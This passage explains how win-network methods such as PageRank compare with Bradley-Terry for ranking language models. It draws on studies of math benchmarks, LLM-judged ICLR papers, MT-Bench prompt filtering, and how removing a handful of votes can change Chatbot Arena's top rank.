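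The researchers marked each answer right or wrong, instead of having a judge compare answers, and turned the marks into matches. On each attempt at a question, a model beat another if it was right and the other was wrong, and they tied if both were right or both were wrong. Every pair therefore had 30 × 80 = 2,400 matches per competition. The reference ranking ordered the models by their average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

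PageRank reproduced the reference ranking exactly in all four competitions and when the researchers pooled the 120 questions. So did Rank Centrality when it counted ties as half-wins. The plain Bradley-Terry model, which ignored ties, matched the reference ranking exactly only for HMMT, the hardest competition, though its rankings for the others were similar. On AIME 2025, its average Kendall correlation with the other methods was 0.916, compared with 0.934 for PageRank.

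This looks like a victory for win networks, but it comes from how each method handled ties. If a_i is model i's accuracy and ties count as half-wins, then i's win fraction against j is

1/2 + (a_i − a_j) / 2

A model with 80% accuracy, for example, scores 60% against a model with 60% accuracy. The more accurate of two models therefore has the higher win fraction against every opponent, so Rank Centrality must rank the models by accuracy. Bradley-Terry must do the same if it counts ties as half-wins. PageRank isn't guaranteed to in general, but it gives the same order with 20 models and accuracies like these. Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry, which gives ties their own probability, also matched the reference every time. Rank Centrality without ties never matched it.

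Ignoring ties makes a balanced schedule uneven, because two models that usually succeed or fail together have few matches left. Hariri and colleagues constructed an example with three models and eight questions. Model A solves six questions, B five and C two. Without the ties, A and B have five matches, A and C eight, and B and C three.

| Model | Questions solved | Wins–losses without ties | Bradley-Terry strength | Loss-scaled PageRank |
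|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9–4 | 4.46 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 5–3 | 4.60 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2–9 | 1 | 1 |

Bradley-Terry puts B first, although A solved more questions and beat B by three matches to two. With ties dropped, most of A's matches are against the weak C, while most of B's are against A, so the model rates B higher for its harder schedule. Repeating the eight questions any number of times would give the same strengths. If ties count as half-wins, every pair has eight matches again and A comes first. Chatbot Arena counts ties this way, so its ranking doesn't have this problem.

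The researchers also ranked the models using only one attempt per question, once for each of the 80 attempts, and compared each ranking with the reference. On the pooled questions, PageRank, Rank Centrality with ties and simple accuracy all had an average Kendall correlation of 0.865, which means that about 93% of pairs were in the right order. Plain Bradley-Terry scored somewhere between 0.807 and 0.860. On the 30 HMMT questions alone, the best correlation fell to 0.790, reached by simple accuracy and several network and voting methods. On the other three competitions, the most accurate method combined the single attempt with one extra answer per question, generated without randomness.

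The experiment shows that a win network can rank language models correctly in a complete round robin, but it doesn't test uneven schedules. Every model played each of the other 19 the same number of times, so no model could gain from playing more. The experiment's version of PageRank also used win rates rather than win counts, which would have hidden any difference in how many matches each pair played.

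### Conference papers judged by a language model

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared network methods with Bradley-Terry for ranking 634 papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The judge was a small Qwen2.5 language model that the researchers had trained to read two titles and abstracts and choose the better paper. It judged about 5% of the possible pairs, or roughly 10,000, so each paper was compared with about 32 others on average. The researchers chose some pairs because the papers covered similar topics and others at random.

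The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the human reviewers. The last column scores each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well it filled its first 20 places with papers above the acceptance threshold.

| Method | Rank correlation with reviewers' scores | Pairs in reviewers' order | Correct accept-or-reject predictions | Top-20 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.409 | 64.5% | 71.9% | 0.71 |
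| Bradley-Terry with a prior | 0.412 | 64.6% | 71.9% | 0.59 |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 64.5% | 71.6% | 0.54 |
| Katz | 0.410 | 64.5% | 70.7% | 0.46 |
| Eigenvector | 0.407 | 64.4% | 70.7% | 0.46 |
| HITS | 0.364 | 62.8% | 67.8% | 0.39 |

The Katz method is much like the win score in Park and Newman's football method, and the eigenvector method is close to Keener's. HITS gives each paper two scores, one for beating others and one for losing to papers that beat many others, and calculates each from the other.

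Bradley-Terry and PageRank were almost equally accurate over the whole list. One correctly predicted the accept-or-reject decision for only two more papers than the other, out of 634. Bradley-Terry scored higher on the top 20 places, with 0.71 to PageRank's 0.54, but that score is sensitive to small changes. Adding a prior to Bradley-Terry lowered its top-20 score to 0.59, even though its overall correlation improved slightly. One set of 20 places at one conference is weak evidence that Bradley-Terry is better at finding the best papers.

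The near tie over the whole list doesn't show that PageRank works well under uneven schedules either. Papers had different opponents, but the design didn't give any group of papers ten times as many comparisons as another, as has happened with some companies' models on Chatbot Arena. The judge's mistakes may also have affected the rankings much more than the schedule did, since every method reversed the reviewers' order for at least 35% of pairs.

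The researchers varied the schedule for Bradley-Terry but don't report doing so for PageRank. Bradley-Terry's correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.401 using only pairs on similar topics, 0.409 using only random pairs, and 0.409 using both.

They also found that, before its extra training, the judge tended to favour whichever paper came first in the prompt, a bias that neither method corrects by itself. Papers with lower identification numbers came first more often, so some papers ranked too high and others too low. This is like a football schedule that gives some teams more home games. The training removed any significant link between a paper's number and its rank.

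### Removing prompts that produce cycles

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) tried to improve a Bradley-Terry ranking by removing inconsistent results before fitting the model. They ranked 20 language models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and writing. They used the original wording of each question and four paraphrases, which made 400 prompts. A judge model compared all 190 pairs of models on every prompt, or 76,000 pairs of answers. They ran the experiment separately with two judges, GPT-5 and the openly available M-Prometheus-14B.

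Each prompt therefore produced a complete round robin, which the researchers treated as a small win network. They counted its cycles of three or four models, excluding those made up entirely of ties. They kept the 25 prompts with the fewest cycles from the 50 in each category. They then repeatedly drew 20 of those prompts, fitted a Bradley-Terry model that counted ties as half-wins, and compared the rankings with one from Chatbot Arena.

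The error measure runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Removing the prompts with the most cycles lowered Bradley-Terry's average error across the eight categories from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with M-Prometheus. The error fell in five of the eight categories with each judge. Ranking the models by wins on all prompts gave errors of 0.065 with GPT-5 and 0.074 with M-Prometheus, slightly better than Bradley-Terry on the same prompts. This isn't surprising, because every pair of models meets on every prompt, so Bradley-Terry has no uneven schedule to correct.

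Discarding results after seeing them can bias a ranking, but Huang and colleagues discarded whole round robins, so the schedule stayed balanced and no model could have only its defeats removed. They could still have removed prompts on which models have real but unusual strengths. The Arena ranking can't show whether they did, because it reflects Arena users' preferences rather than the models' true strengths.

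The main experiments used Bradley-Terry for the final ranking, so they don't compare it with PageRank. However, removing cycles should bring Bradley-Terry and loss-scaled PageRank closer together.

### How few votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* looks for the votes whose removal would do most to reverse the order of two models. It uses a quick approximation to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between the two ratings, then deletes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changes.

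Deleting two of the 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In those two votes, the version in second place had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows the smallest number of changes each team found that would put a different competitor first.

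| Record | Votes or matches | Deletions, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
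| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis, top players | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Neither team could try deleting every possible set of votes, so a smaller set than either found may exist. This matters most for WebDev Arena, where one team needed 179 deletions and the other needed 18. The basketball figures show that the problem isn't specific to language models.

MT-Bench was the most stable of the language-model rankings. The 2025 researchers suggest its expert judges and carefully written questions may explain this. MT-Bench also includes only six models, and they found that rankings were harder to change when the gaps between ratings were larger.

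These numbers are for the worst possible choice of votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. They also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move far enough ahead that the two models' uncertainty intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting this test took 13 times as many changes on average.

Deleting two votes can change which model ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its 5,000 votes against average opponents, a weak model wins 30% of its 5,000, and the weak model has beaten the strong one once. Deleting that vote raises the strong model's Bradley-Terry rating by about 0.14 Elo points if the other ratings stay fixed. Two such deletions can change first place only if the top two models are within about 0.3 points of each other. With 5,000 votes, the 95% interval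 for the strong model's rating is about 10 points either way, so such models should already be ranked as tied.

Both teams studied only Bradley-Terry rankings, but the same calculation works for loss-scaled PageRank. Deleting the vote raises the strong model by about 0.12 points, slightly less than under Bradley-Terry. It lowers the weak model by about 0.27 points, almost twice the 0.14 under Bradley-Terry, because loss-scaled PageRank gives extra credit for a win over a strong model.

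Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that nine extra votes could change first place on Chatbot Arena, even if the person adding them could choose only which models met and not who won. The researchers assumed that the higher-rated model would win every added match, so this result doesn't show that Bradley-Terry depends on the schedule. If a model has a 55% chance of winning each match and wins all nine, it gets about four more wins than expected. If the added results had followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, they would have had no effect on average.

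The same paper reports that removing an influential model, together with all its votes, can reorder much of the ranking. If the results fitted Bradley-Terry exactly, removing a model would not change the strengths of the others, as long as enough matches still connected them. With real votes, a large change must come from chance, from having too few matches to connect the remaining models well, or from results that don't fit Bradley-Terry.

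### Testing both methods on an arena's votes

The two studies that ran PageRank and Bradley-Terry on the same results, by Hariri and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, didn't use an arena's votes. The two vote-removal studies used arena votes but fitted only Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison of Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and random-walk methods on head-to-head results between language models, and report that it emphasised differences in stability and sensitivity. A test of the schedule's effect would also have to change how often the models meet while keeping their win rates the same.

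Anyone with a large set of arena votes could test how the schedule affects each method by ranking the models with both, then deleting a random half of the votes involving some of the models and ranking them again. Random deletion leaves each pair's win rate the same on average, so only the schedule changes. Repeating the test with different random deletions would separate the effect of the schedule from luck. The test doesn't require knowing the models' true order, unlike a comparison with human experts or another leaderboard.

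Without running the test, we can predict that halving a model's votes would roughly halve its undamped PageRank, enough to move it below almost any model that kept all its votes and had faced similar opponents. This follows from the formula as long as the votes fit Bradley-Terry reasonably well. The experiments on mathematics questions and conference papers don't contradict it, because neither gave some competitors many times more matches than others.

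It is harder to predict how loss-scaled PageRank would compare with Bradley-Terry. The two would give the same order on average if the votes fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but arena votes don't quite fit it. Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing for related models hardly changed Bradley-Terry ratings on Chatbot Arena, but loss-scaled PageRank could react differently. The near tie between PageRank and Bradley-Terry on conference papers doesn't help with the prediction, because Zheng and colleagues used PageRank with random jumps and didn't divide by losses.

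Outsiders could run the test on only part of Arena's real schedule, because the company doesn't release all its votes.
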